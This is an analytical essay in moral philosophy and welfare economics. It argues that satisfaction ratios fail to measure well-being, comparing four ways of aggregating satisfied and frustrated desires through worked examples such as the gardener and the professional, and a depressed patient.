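# Whether Preference Satisfaction Tracks Well-Being, and Why Satisfaction Ratios Fail to Measure It

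## What preference-satisfaction theories of well-being claim

Preference-satisfaction theories of well-being hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. In moral philosophy, they compete with theories that define well-being by pleasure or by a fixed list of goods. In welfare economics, which ranks policies by how well off they leave people, they have long been close to the default. Their basic claim is too weak to support a measure of well-being such as the satisfaction ratio, the share of a person's wants that are satisfied, although the theories seem to suggest it.

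### Well-being, desire and preference

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates what is good for someone from what is morally or aesthetically good. A gift to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, without necessarily being good for the giver. A theory of well-being tries to identify what is good for people in itself, so philosophers also set aside things that help only as a means, such as money and medicine. Well-being can describe a whole life or part of one, and it can be negative, as it is for someone in unending agony.

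A desire is a want for a single state of affairs, such as that it rain tomorrow or that one's daughter pass her exam. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) separates desire from preference by structure. Desire relates a person to one object, while preference relates a person to two, one of which the person ranks above the other. Everyday speech hardly distinguishes the words, and the choice between them often doesn't matter.

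The distinction between desires and preferences matters for anyone who wants to count satisfactions. A desire has a strength, and its object either obtains or does not, so it can be tallied as satisfied or frustrated. Now suppose someone prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, and gets an orange. Her ranking doesn't show whether the orange was nearly as good as the apple or barely better than the pear. One could count her preference for oranges over pears as satisfied and her preference for apples over oranges as frustrated, but then adding a bruised banana that she ranks below the orange would improve the tally, even though she still gets the same orange. Preferences over gambles give information about the distances between options. If she would swap the orange for an even chance of an apple or a pear, then on the standard assumptions of decision theory the orange lies less than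 halfway up from pear to apple. But these distances don't determine the point at which getting an option counts as satisfaction. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that comparing preference satisfaction between people also raises a conceptual problem that comparing their desire satisfaction does not.

The preference-satisfaction theories that philosophers discuss weight each desire by its strength, because counting satisfied desires equally gives the wrong results. Greaves and Lederman imagine a person with a strong desire for a good job and a weak desire for a new bicycle. If well-being were the number of satisfied desires, getting only the bicycle would be as good for her as getting only the job, which is plainly wrong. They point out that the same objection applies to a theory that uses the percentage of desires satisfied, so the crudest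 satisfaction ratio fails even in this simple case.

An aversion is a want that something not be the case. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, describes two ways to represent one. A theorist can treat a person's aversion to war as a desire for war with negative strength, or as an ordinary desire that there be no war. Barrett takes aversions to be psychologically distinct from desires, which favours the first way. Some formulas for well-being give different totals depending on which representation is used.

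"Satisfied" is also a technical word here. A desire is satisfied when what the person wants is the case, whether or not they know it or feel anything. In a standard example from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984), Parfit meets a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never sees him again. The stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing, so Parfit's desire is satisfied although he feels no satisfaction. Hemmerich also allows for partial satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, which suits a desire such as wanting one's children to be happy.

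### The theory and its rivals

Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes the simplest form of the desire-satisfaction theory, on which getting what one wants is good in itself for a person and not getting it is bad in itself. Most defenders agree that a stronger desire makes for a greater benefit when satisfied and a greater harm when frustrated. They agree less about whether the desire's duration also matters. To evaluate a whole life, some add up the satisfactions and frustrations within it, while others hold that the best life is the one the person most wants to lead. These two views can conflict, because a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction in it.

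The preference version is inherently comparative. One state of affairs is better for a person than another if and only if that person prefers it, all things considered.

Few defend either version without qualification. Parfit rejected the unrestricted theory because he thought it implausible that the stranger's recovery makes his own life go better. Its defenders usually restrict it to desires about one's own life, to desires for things wanted for their own sake, or to idealised preferences, which are those a person would have if fully informed and reasoning well. These amendments change which desires count but keep the central idea that wanting something is what makes it good for the person.

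Parfit also introduced the now standard division of theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern advocate, measured a pleasure chiefly by its intensity and duration. A familiar difficulty is that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and solving a problem share no obvious common feeling. Parfit suggested that what pleasures have in common is that people want them while having them. This brings hedonism close to a desire theory, but hedonism still counts only experiences. Suppose a man strongly wants his friends not to deceive him, but they do, and he never finds out and his experience is no different. Hedonism implies that he is no worse off, whereas a desire theory implies that he is, because something he wanted about his own life is not so.

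Objective-list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates for the good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his candidates for the bad things include betrayal and deception. Desire theorists and list theorists can agree that deception is bad for the deceived man, but they explain it differently. Desire theorists say it is bad for him because he wants not to be deceived, whereas list theorists say people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. Much of the dispute is about cases where the theories disagree about what is good for someone, such as a person who knows all the facts and still has no interest at all in something on the list.

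### Constituting well-being and indicating it

People who use preferences to judge well-being may be relying on either of two claims. The constitutive claim is that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. The evidential claim is only that people's preferences are a good sign of what benefits them, whatever benefit consists in. Similarly, a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever, although a fever does not consist in the height of the mercury.

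Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that economists need only the evidential claim. Their target is cost-benefit analysis, which infers people's preferences from what they are willing to pay and measures welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. They conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people do not always prefer what is in their own interest, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. But when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. A desire theorist will reply that the counterexamples disappear once the theory counts only informed and self-regarding preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejects this reply, holding that even informed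 and rational preferences do not constitute well-being.

Hersch sets out conditions for the evidential claim in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* A choice is evidence of what benefits the chooser if the chooser has true beliefs about the options, is competent to judge what serves his or her well-being, and is aiming at it. Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing it contains arsenic fails the first condition. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger fails the third, so her choice shows little about what is good for her.

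An economist needs some prior idea of what is good for people to tell when the conditions hold. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes lives better and illness makes them worse. Hersch objects that the same platitudes equally support using life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy figures. When these measures and people's choices point to different policies as best, the evidential account gives no reason to favour the choices. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also finds the defence incomplete. Hersch's objection seems right, but it still leaves preferences as one fallible indicator among several, which is much less than economists have often claimed for them.

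Whether satisfied preferences are evidence of well-being or are what well-being consists of affects how we should interpret a failure of the satisfaction ratio. Suppose a person's ratio goes up while her life gets no better. If preferences are only evidence, the ratio was misleading in her case, and we need to learn when this happens. If well-being consists of satisfied preferences and the ratio is the right way to add them up, the ratio can't be misleading. Either her life has improved after all, or her case is a counterexample to the theory.

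### Why people hold the theory

The most influential argument for the desire theory is that what is good for someone must be able to engage that person. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that denying this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". He held that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. Heathwood suspects that this simply seems right to many people. It is hard to believe that one can benefit a woman by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. But the argument supports the desire theory less than its defenders sometimes suppose. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, reports that many philosophers accept Railton's constraint but agree little on what it requires, and he thinks that hedonists should accept it too. The constraint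 is also only a necessary condition. A person could accept that nothing benefits us unless it engages us and still deny that everything we want benefits us when we get it.

A different motive is respect for the individual's own judgement. The economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that only a person's own wants and preferences can finally settle what is good or bad for that person. On this view, a planner or philosopher who thinks he knows better has no independent standard to appeal to. Part of the principle's appeal may come from a belief about democracy instead. Hersch notes that one might want governments to satisfy people's preferences simply because a democracy ought to enact the will of the people, which would be a reason to defer to preferences even if satisfying them did nobody any good.

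Economists also had a more practical reason. A.C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he wanted something he could measure. He saw that money could be related to those states only indirectly, through desires and aversions. What people will pay shows how much they want a thing, and he took how much they want it as some evidence of the welfare they will get from it. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and came to treat preference satisfaction as constituting well-being. Measurability explains why the idea spread, but it is not much of a reason to think it true, since preferences could be a measurable sign of well-being without their satisfaction being what well-being consists of.

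Heathwood's own argument is perhaps the most persuasive, because it tests the theory instead of assuming it. Getting what one wants seems to be at least one good thing, and Heathwood considers whether it could be the only one. This hypothesis accounts well for the goods that rival theories list. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they seem good for everybody, and it is at least arguable that they don't benefit the rare person who has no interest in them. The hypothesis also largely avoids the best-known objection to hedonism, which involves an imagined machine that would give a person a lifetime of pleasant experiences. People want to do things and to have real friends, and the machine provides neither. As Heathwood grants, the argument is only as good as the theory's answers to the objections against it.

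### What the basic claim leaves open

All of these considerations support a principle that Hemmerich calls Better Satisfied than Frustrated: other things being equal, it is better for a person to have a desire satisfied than frustrated. Much of the debate over the desire theory has been about which desires this principle covers. The principle is very weak, though, because it only compares outcomes in which the person has the desire.

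The principle implies nothing about whether gaining or losing a desire is good for someone, though people do both all the time. A man who has always wanted to play the piano may learn to play, or he may stop wanting to. The principle implies that learning is better for him than continuing to want in vain, but it leaves open whether losing the desire is better than wanting in vain, or as good as learning. Satisfying one desire also often creates others. Once he can play, he may want a better instrument and an audience, and get neither. Whether learning was good for him all things considered then depends partly on whether acquiring those frustrated desires was bad for him, which the principle does not settle.

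It also does not yield a level of well-being. Hemmerich argues that the theory needs an aggregation principle for this, a rule that combines all of a person's satisfied and frustrated desires into one measure of how well off that person is. The proposed rules conflict, and critics doubt that any of them is plausible when people gain and lose desires over time. Barrett (2021) tries to rebut this objection in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*. Consider two sisters whose desires are all equally strong. The elder has ten desires, nine of them satisfied, and the younger has two, both satisfied. The younger has the higher ratio, but the elder has more satisfied desires. Someone who accepts every argument given so far for the desire theory still could not say which sister is better off.

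## Four ways to compute well-being from satisfied preferences

To say which of the two sisters is better off, a desire theorist needs a rule for combining desires. Hemmerich sets out four such rules, building on work by Barrett and by the philosophers Willem van der Deijl and Huub Brouwer. He writes them as formulas, so readers can check exactly where they agree and differ.

### The formulas

All four rules use the same two quantities, D(x) and S(x). D(x) is the strength of a person's desire for x at a given time, where x is a feature the world might have, such as rain tomorrow. D(x) is zero if she does not care about x either way, and it is the net strength if she both wants x and is averse to it. S(x) is the degree to which x obtains, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). A desire of strength 6 that is half satisfied provides 3 units of satisfied desire. Σ means "add up over everything the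 person wants or is averse to", and W is the person's well-being at that time. The well-being of a whole life would need a further rule for combining the values of W at different times. Aversions complicate matters, so we assume for now that the person has only desires with positive strengths.

Totalism is the view that well-being is the sum of the strengths of a person's satisfied desires:

W = Σ D(x)S(x)

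A frustrated desire adds nothing to this sum, but it doesn't take anything away either.

The satisfaction ratio, which philosophers call proportionalism, divides the same sum by the strength of all the person's desires, satisfied or not:

W = Σ D(x)S(x) / Σ |D(x)|

The vertical bars turn a negative strength into a positive one, which makes a difference only when there are aversions.

The net balance, or differentialism, subtracts frustrated desire from satisfied desire. Since S(x) is the degree to which a desire is satisfied, 1 − S(x) is the degree to which it is frustrated:

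W = Σ D(x)S(x) − Σ D(x)(1 − S(x)) = Σ D(x)(2S(x) − 1)

Hemmerich thinks one can read both Heathwood and Parfit as suggesting this rule. The shorter version of the formula shows that the rule is totalism with satisfaction measured from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. A desire exactly half satisfied then counts for nothing, as if the person had never had it. Someone who finds that odd might combine the net balance with the view that desires are either wholly satisfied or wholly frustrated, though Hemmerich takes no position on this.

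Antifrustrationism counts only the frustrated desires:

W = −Σ D(x)(1 − S(x))

Peter Singer, who once tentatively held this view, compared an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit, so the highest possible score is 0, and even one weak frustrated desire puts someone below it. Singer suggested adding a positive number L to the formula to allow for a normal amount of frustration. If L is the same for everyone, it affects whose life counts as good overall, but not who is better off than whom.

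Let T be the total strength of a person's satisfied desires and F the total strength of her frustrated ones. Totalism measures well-being as T, the ratio as T/(T + F), the net balance as T − F, and antifrustrationism as −F. When someone satisfies a desire she already has, T rises and F falls by the same amount, so she is better off under all four rules. The principle that it is better to have a desire satisfied than frustrated therefore can't be used to decide which rule is right, because all four are consistent with it.

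The four rules also always agree about two people who have the same total amount of desire. If T + F is the same for both, whoever has more satisfied desire has less frustrated desire, and so ranks higher on every rule. The rules can disagree only when the total differs, either between people or between stages of one person's life. For the sisters, totalism and the net balance rank the elder higher, and the other two rules rank the younger higher.

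### The gardener and the professional

In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips describes a more lifelike pair. A rural gardener leads a simple life, has relatively few preferences and satisfies most of them. An urban professional has many more preferences and satisfies more of them in total, but a smaller share. Philips gives no numbers, so suppose all the preferences are equally strong, the gardener has ten and satisfies nine, and the professional has a hundred and satisfies seventy.

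| Rule | Gardener | Professional | Who is better off | Satisfied desires (out of 100) the professional needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 9 | 70 | Professional | 9 |
| Net balance | 9 − 1 = 8 | 70 − 30 = 40 | Professional | 54 |
| Satisfaction ratio | 9/10 = 0.9 | 70/100 = 0.7 | Gardener | 90 |
| Antifrustrationism | −1 | −30 | Gardener | 99 |

The last column shows how much the rules differ. Totalism implies that a professional who satisfied only 10 desires and had 90 frustrated would still be better off than the gardener, while antifrustrationism implies that one who satisfied 98 and had 2 frustrated would still be worse off. Both implications are hard to believe. The other two rules set less extreme thresholds, but they still disagree about every professional who satisfies between 55 and 89 of the 100 desires, which probably covers many real lives.

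These results also depend on the assumption that all the desires are equally strong. Suppose the gardener's one frustrated desire is to have a child, and that it is nine times as strong as each of the others. She still gets nine of the ten things she wants, but her satisfied and frustrated desires now have the same total strength. Her ratio falls to 0.5, below the professional's 0.7, and her net balance falls to zero. She is still ahead only under antifrustrationism, at −9 against the professional's −30.

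Philips uses the pair of lives to criticise the preference-satisfaction theory, which he calls utility theory. He argues that a clear account of our good would let us determine which life is better, but this theory doesn't, nor does it explain how to count preferences. This is partly unfair, since each of the four rules gives an answer once we know how strong the preferences are and how fully each is satisfied. But he is right that the basic theory gives no reason to choose one rule over another.

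He also objects that a desire may have no fixed strength. People say they want things like love, excitement, beauty and the use of their talents out of life, and most of them want a balance. Someone may prefer more love to more excitement up to a point, and beyond that point prefer more excitement to one more person who loves her. How strongly she wants love then depends on how much love and excitement she already has, but all four formulas assess each desire separately and then add the results. A theorist could recalculate the strengths whenever her situation changes, or add a desire for balance to the list, but either step makes the calculation much less straightforward than it looks. The degrees of satisfaction are no easier to determine, since few people could say how far they are from exactly the amount of excitement they would like. Philips himself gives up the theory and holds instead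 that a being's good lies roughly in a favourable fit between its nature and the world. For someone who keeps the theory, these difficulties affect all four formulas about equally, so they don't help with the choice between them.

### Carlyle's fraction and James's

The advice to be content by wanting less is ancient. Thomas Carlyle expressed it as arithmetic in *Sartor Resartus*, a comic work of the 1830s about a fictional German professor, Diogenes Teufelsdröckh. The professor thinks people are unhappy because they overestimate what they deserve. They assume they are due some average lot, and count anything above it as happiness and anything below it as misery. A man who believes he deserves to hang will be happy to be shot instead, while a shoeblack given half the universe would quarrel with the owner of the other half. The professor concludes that one can increase the "Fraction of Life"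 "not so much by increasing your Numerator as by lessening your Denominator". Since one divided by zero is infinity, he advises his reader to claim no wages at all.

Carlyle's fraction differs slightly from the satisfaction ratio. It divides what a person gets by what he thinks he is owed, and what he gets doesn't depend on what he claims, so the fraction grows without limit as his claims shrink towards zero (though it is undefined at zero). The satisfaction ratio counts only satisfied desires in its numerator, so it can't exceed 1. Someone who gives up all his unsatisfied desires reaches that maximum. If he gives up his satisfied desires too, the ratio becomes zero divided by zero, and the formula assigns him no level of well-being.

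Carlyle also probably did not mean the fraction as a serious measure of how well a life goes. Bacon (1993), in *Dividing By Zero*, traces the passage to an earlier journal entry and argues that the metaphor both supports and undermines itself. On her reading, it lets Carlyle express the tension between practising self-denial and trying to control one's destiny. The text partly supports this reading. Soon after the arithmetic, the professor moves towards giving up the whole calculation, declaring that there is something higher in people than the love of happiness, and that they can do without happiness and find blessedness instead.

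William James took up the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he defines self-esteem as success divided by pretensions, meaning what people have staked themselves on being or doing. James had staked himself on being a psychologist, so it mortified him if others knew more psychology than he did, but his ignorance of Greek did not trouble him at all. The second-best boxer in the world may be ashamed of himself, while a puny man anyone could beat feels no shame because he gave up that ambition long ago. James observes that lowering the denominator raises the fraction just as well as raising the numerator does, and he quotes Carlyle's advice to reduce one's claim of wages to zero.

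James's examples are convincing, but they concern how people feel about themselves. The puny man has no pretensions as a boxer, but he surely wants not to be beaten up, and a beating would make him worse off even if it left his self-esteem intact. The satisfaction ratio has to include wants of this kind, which James's fraction leaves out. James also had reservations about raising the fraction by giving up pretensions. He saw the same method in the Stoics, who stopped regarding as their own anything they could lose through bad luck. He thought that only "narrow and unsympathetic characters" could hold this attitude habitually. Sympathetic people instead take more and more into the self, so more can go wrong for them. So even James, who defended the fraction as psychology, did not think that the person with the highest fraction was living best.

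### The case for the ratio

The ratio's clearest advantage is in comparing people, which, as Barrett points out, most moral and political theories require. Totalism can compare the gardener's 9 with the professional's 70 only if a unit of desire is the same size in both of them. Suppose the gardener wants everything on her list ten times as intensely as the original figures assumed. Her total would rise from 9 to 90 and her net balance from 8 to 80, and she would overtake the professional on both. Her ratio would stay at 0.9, because the numerator and the denominator would both be ten times larger. We can therefore compare two people's ratios without knowing how the intensity of their desires compares, as long as we can compare the strengths of desires within each person. The scale also has the same maximum for everyone, since a ratio of 1 always means that a person has everything they want.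 Range-normalised scores, which place people between their own worst and best options, appeal to economists for similar reasons.

But because the ratio is independent of units, it reflects the strengths of desires within one life and ignores differences in intensity between whole lives. If the gardener cares ten times as much as the original figures assumed, a theorist who weights desires by strength should say that this affects how well off she is compared with the professional, yet the ratio stays the same. This suggests that the ratio may be a reasonable stopgap when nobody knows how intense people's desires are. Its independence from units is a weaker argument for thinking that well-being itself is a proportion.

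The ratio also has the advantage of not penalising people for having few desires. On totalism, the gardener can never score more than 10, because she has only ten desires of equal strength, and the professional is already nearly eight times as well off as she is. Yet the gardener has almost everything she wants, and it seems wrong to rate her life lower just because she wants fewer things. But the ratio also ignores the number of desires when none are satisfied. A person whose only desire is frustrated has a ratio of 0, and so does a person with a hundred equally strong desires who gets none of them. Because only the proportion matters, a person can also raise their ratio by losing frustrated desires.

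The third argument rests on what Van der Deijl and Brouwer call the Epicurean intuition, that it is bad in itself for a person to gain an unsatisfied desire and good in itself to lose one. Suppose the gardener sees a neighbour's sailing boat and begins to long for one, which she will never be able to afford. Her total is still 9, so on totalism the longing makes no difference to her well-being. Many people would say that she is now a little worse off. Measuring her well-being by the ratio gives that result, since her ratio falls from 9/10 to 9/11, or about 0.82.

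This is a problem for totalism, but it gives the ratio no advantage over the other two rules. The gardener's net balance also falls, from 8 to 7, and her antifrustrationist score falls from −1 to −2. Totalists also don't accept that the intuition defeats their theory. Barrett argues that totalism escapes Van der Deijl and Brouwer's objections, recommends it to anyone who thinks that well-being depends on a person's own attitudes, and suggests that it may also be able to handle adaptive desires. A totalist could also say that longing for a boat is usually unpleasant, and that the gardener is worse off because she dislikes the feeling. That would explain most of the intuition without treating the frustrated desire as bad in itself. It wouldn't cover a frustrated desire that never bothers the person, but the intuition seems much weaker in that case.

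### Aversions and negative levels

Aversions reveal a more serious fault in the ratio. If a person has an aversion to war of strength 5, totalism can treat it as a negative desire, with D(war) = −5, or as a desire for no war. The first gives −5 if there is a war and 0 if there is not, while the second gives 0 if there is a war and 5 if there is not. Peace is better than war by 5 either way, but the person's level of well-being is different. The net balance is −5 in war and 5 in peace however the aversion is represented.

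Hemmerich points to an awkward consequence of that consistency by asking whether he would be better off if he formed a strong aversion to eating blue apples. According to the net balance, he would be, because an aversion to something that doesn't happen counts as a gain. He suggests that defenders of the rule could deny that aversions are a separate kind of attitude, or count unrealised aversions as neutral. The first option does not seem to help, since forming a strong desire never to eat a blue apple would raise the net balance by just as much.

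Antifrustrationism needs a repair as well. In the simple formula, a negative desire that the world does not realise raises well-being, and one that it does realise makes no difference, which is the wrong way round. Hemmerich's corrected version separates the two attitudes:

W = −Σ₊ D(x)(1 − S(x)) + Σ₋ D(x)S(x)

Here Σ₊ sums over the things the person desires and Σ₋ over the things the person is averse to. Frustrated desires and realised aversions now both lower well-being, and nothing raises it above zero.

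With negative strengths allowed, the satisfaction ratio runs from −1 to 1. A person's ratio is 1 if he has at least one desire, no aversions, and every desire is fully satisfied. It is −1 if he has no desires, has at least one aversion, and everything he is averse to has fully come about. A man who is averse only to pain and isolation, each with a strength of 5, and who is in constant pain and completely alone, has a ratio of −10/10, or −1. If he then forms a desire of strength 10 to see the sea again, which he never will, the desire adds nothing to the numerator and 10 to the denominator, so his ratio becomes −10/20, or −0.5. According to the formula, this unsatisfied desire has made his life half as bad as it was. If the desire had a strength of 90, his ratio would be −0.1, which is close to neutral, even though he would be in just as much pain and just as alone.

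Hemmerich points out that the same thing happens from any negative starting level. An unsatisfied desire enlarges the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, so it always moves the ratio towards zero. This lowers well-being for people above zero, as the Epicurean intuition requires, but raises it for people below zero. So for the people who are worst off, the rule conflicts with one of the main reasons for adopting it. New aversions have a similar effect at positive levels. If the gardener, at 9/10, forms an aversion to blue apples and never meets one, she drops to 9/11, as she did when she began to long for the boat.

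A defender of the ratio can remove most of this anomaly by treating every aversion as a desire that something not be so. The man in pain then has two frustrated desires and a ratio of 0/10, and the longing for the sea makes it 0/20, which is no higher. For anyone above zero, a new frustrated desire lowers the ratio. But the defender has to give up the idea that aversion is a distinct attitude, and the scale now runs from 0 to 1, so the formula no longer marks where a life becomes bad. Doubling the ratio and subtracting 1 would put that point at a ratio of one half, and gives the same result as dividing the net balance by the total strength of the person's desires. Even then, the man stays at the bottom of the scale whether he has two frustrated desires, three or a hundred, so the Epicurean intuition still fails in his case.

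## How erasing and recounting preferences changes the ratio

A person's satisfaction ratio goes up when she gets more of what she wants. It also goes up when she stops wanting things she lacks or starts wanting things she already has, and it can go up when someone lists her wants differently. We can calculate the size of each effect from the formula, and the algebra is short if we leave out aversions and consider only desires with positive strengths.

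### What one desire does to the ratio

Let D be the total strength of a person's desires and R her ratio, so that her satisfied desires have a strength of RD. Suppose she forms one more desire, of strength d, which the world satisfies to degree s, and nothing else changes. The numerator grows by ds and the denominator by d, so her new ratio is (RD + ds)/(D + d). Subtracting R gives the change:

Change from gaining a desire = d(s − R)/(D + d)

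If she loses such a desire instead, the numerator shrinks by ds and the denominator by d. Her new ratio is (RD − ds)/(D − d), provided she has other desires left, and the change is:

Change from losing a desire = d(R − s)/(D − d)

In both cases the direction of the change depends only on whether s is above or below R, because the ratio is the average degree to which a person's desires are satisfied, weighted by strength. A student can raise her average mark by dropping her worst subject, without learning anything. Adding a desire that is 60 per cent satisfied raises the ratio of someone at 0.5 and lowers the ratio of someone at 0.7. Hemmerich notes that a new, fully satisfied desire raises the ratio of anyone who is not already at 1. Similarly, losing a wholly frustrated desire raises the ratio of anyone above 0.

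A defender of the ratio can point out that satisfying a frustrated desire always raises the ratio at least as much as losing the desire does. Satisfying a wholly frustrated desire of strength d adds d/D to the ratio, while losing it adds dR/(D − d). The second figure divided by the first is RD/(D − d), which is the share of her other desires, weighted by strength, that are satisfied. So someone who has 80 per cent of everything else she wants gains 80 per cent as much from giving up a frustrated desire as from satisfying it, and someone who has everything else she wants gains the same either way. Oddly, the higher a person's ratio already is, the less it matters whether she gets what she still lacks or just stops wanting it.

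### Three ways from 0.5 to 0.75

Suppose a woman has twelve desires, each of strength 1, and six of them are satisfied, so her ratio is 0.5. She could raise it to 0.75 by getting three of the six things she lacks, or by ceasing to care about four of them. She could also reach 0.75 by forming twelve trivially satisfied desires, meaning desires already satisfied when she forms them. Hemmerich's examples include the desire to live past the age of five and the desire to be liked by one's friends, if one already is.

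| What happens | Satisfied desires out of all desires | Ratio | Total | Net balance | Frustrated desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6/12 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| She gets three things she wants | 9/12 | 0.75 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| She stops wanting four things she lacks | 6/8 | 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| She starts wanting twelve things that are already so | 18/24 | 0.75 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

No one could tell from her ratio alone which of the three changes had happened. The other rules distinguish them but rank them differently. On totalism, losing the four desires makes no difference to her well-being, while the twelve new ones triple it. Antifrustrationism, which counts only the last column, implies that the new desires do nothing for her and that losing four frustrated ones is better than getting three things she wants. The ratio looks wrong here whether or not new satisfied desires benefit anyone.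 Even someone who thinks all three changes are good for her has no reason to think they are equally good.

The ratio does rise more when she gets something she lacks than when she loses a frustrated desire or gains a satisfied one. If she has six satisfied and six frustrated desires, her ratio is 0.5. Getting one of the things she lacks adds about 0.083, losing one frustrated desire adds about 0.045, and gaining one satisfied desire adds about 0.038. But each further frustrated desire she loses raises the ratio more than the one before, and losing the last raises it from 6/7 to 1, a gain of about 0.143. New satisfied desires add less and less. She would need 48 of them to go from 0.5 to 0.9, and no number of them would bring her to 1 while any desire remained frustrated.

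Her ratio can rise without her losing or gaining any desires. If she comes to care a third as much about each of the six things she lacks, their combined strength falls from 6 to 2, and her ratio is 6/8. If she instead comes to want the six things she has three times as strongly, her ratio is 18/24. Weighting by strength therefore makes the ratio easier to raise without satisfying any more desires, because people's enthusiasm for things changes more often than their list of wants.

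Sometimes a rise of this kind seems right, since a man who gets over a hopeless infatuation is probably better off. But the ratio rises by the same amount whatever the person has stopped wanting, and however they stopped, as long as the strengths and degrees of satisfaction are the same.

### Listing the same desires differently

The ratio can also change when nothing about the person changes. Suppose one of the woman's six satisfied desires is for a thirteen-day holiday with her sister. We could just as well say that she has thirteen desires, one for each day with her sister. She then has 18 satisfied desires out of 24, a ratio of 0.75, although her life and her state of mind have not changed. If the holiday had been one of the six things she lacked, counting it by days would have given 6/24, or 0.25.

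This problem affects the other rules too. Dividing up the woman's satisfied desire for a holiday raises her total satisfaction from 6 to 18 and her net balance from 0 to 12. Dividing up a frustrated desire raises her total frustration from 6 to 18. The ratio is bounded, so its errors can't grow without limit, but any rule that adds up separate desires needs a way to tell how many there are.

One remedy is to weight the desires by strength. If the desire for the holiday has a strength of 1, each desire for a single day could have a strength of 1/13, so that the thirteen together count as much as the one. If the sisters go home after twelve days, the ratio is the same whether we count one desire as 12/13 satisfied or count twelve small desires as satisfied and one as frustrated. In general, dividing a desire makes no difference to the ratio as long as the strengths of the parts add up to the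 strength of the whole, and the whole is satisfied to the average degree of its parts, weighted by strength.

But real desires often don't meet the first condition. Someone may strongly want a pair of gloves but hardly want a single glove, so the desires for the left and right gloves add up to much less than the desire for the pair. The sum can also be too large. If the woman rated her desires out of ten, she might give the holiday an 8 and each of the thirteen days a 7, so the days would add up to 91. A theorist could scale the sevens down until they add up to 8, but that assumes that the thirteen desires are really one desire described in detail, which is what the weights were supposed to establish.

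Hemmerich's formulas avoid the simplest kind of double counting: if a person has several desires for exactly the same thing, they use only her net desire for it. This doesn't help when she wants different things that overlap. In Hemmerich's example, Halima is adopting a child called Irene. She wants to care for Irene as her child, and she has also always wanted to be a mother. Hemmerich holds that satisfying each desire contributes separately to her well-being, even though satisfying the first guarantees that the second is satisfied. This seems right, because if the adoption fell through and Halima adopted another child, she would be a mother but would still have lost Irene.

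But the same reasoning supports counting the thirteen days separately, since the woman could spend Monday with her sister and not Tuesday. When one desire could be satisfied without another, we have good reason to count them as two, but we could still divide them further. Weighting by strength therefore solves the counting problem only for someone who already knows which desires are basic and how strong each is. A theorist could avoid the problem by giving a single value to each whole outcome, as economists do when they work from preferences over gambles. There would then be no list of desires to count, and so no ratio of satisfied desires to all desires.

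### Depression

Depression is the clearest case of how losing desires affects the ratio. Hemmerich imagines Anna, who has lost every desire and aversion except the desire to lie in bed all day, which she satisfies. Her ratio is 1, so by this measure nobody could be better off. Hemmerich takes this objection from Van der Deijl and Brouwer. He adds that antifrustrationism also gives Anna the highest possible score, because she has no unsatisfied desires. Totalism and the net balance imply that her well-being is positive but far from the best possible, which he counts in their favour.

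The net balance does less well if we compare Anna with her earlier self. Suppose she used to have the twelve desires described above, six of them satisfied, and depression removed all but one satisfied desire. Her ratio has risen from 0.5 to 1, and her net balance has risen from 0 to 1 because she lost six frustrated desires and only five satisfied ones. Of the four rules, only totalism implies that she is worse off, because the number of her satisfied desires fell from six to one.

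The ratio also has the strange implication that treatment could make Anna worse off. If she recovers and has ten equally strong desires, nine of which are satisfied, her ratio falls from 1 to 0.9. No treatment could raise it above 1, so the best a doctor could do on this measure is keep it there by restoring only desires that are already satisfied.

Anna is an extreme case, but some real patients resemble her. Spaid (2020), in *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression*, argues that people with clinical depression have very few desires and that nearly all of these are satisfied. He concludes that the desire theory can't explain why depression is bad for them without changes that make the theory unattractive for other reasons. His description seems too strong for depression in general. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, makes a more limited claim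 about anhedonia, a symptom that involves losing interest or pleasure in almost all activities. Some patients lose the motivation to do things but still enjoy them when they happen, and Tully finds it unclear whether these patients have lost their desires. Others lose the enjoyment as well. They come to expect less pleasure from an activity, so their motivation weakens until they no longer want to do it.

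A defender of the ratio could try to lower Anna's score by finding frustrated desires that the calculation left out. Anna might, for instance, want to start wanting things again. If this desire were as strong as her desire to stay in bed, her ratio would be 1/2. Tully accepts that people with milder depression often have such desires. But animals and small children can be depressed too, and they probably don't have desires about their own desires, so frustrated desires of this kind can't fully explain why depression is bad.

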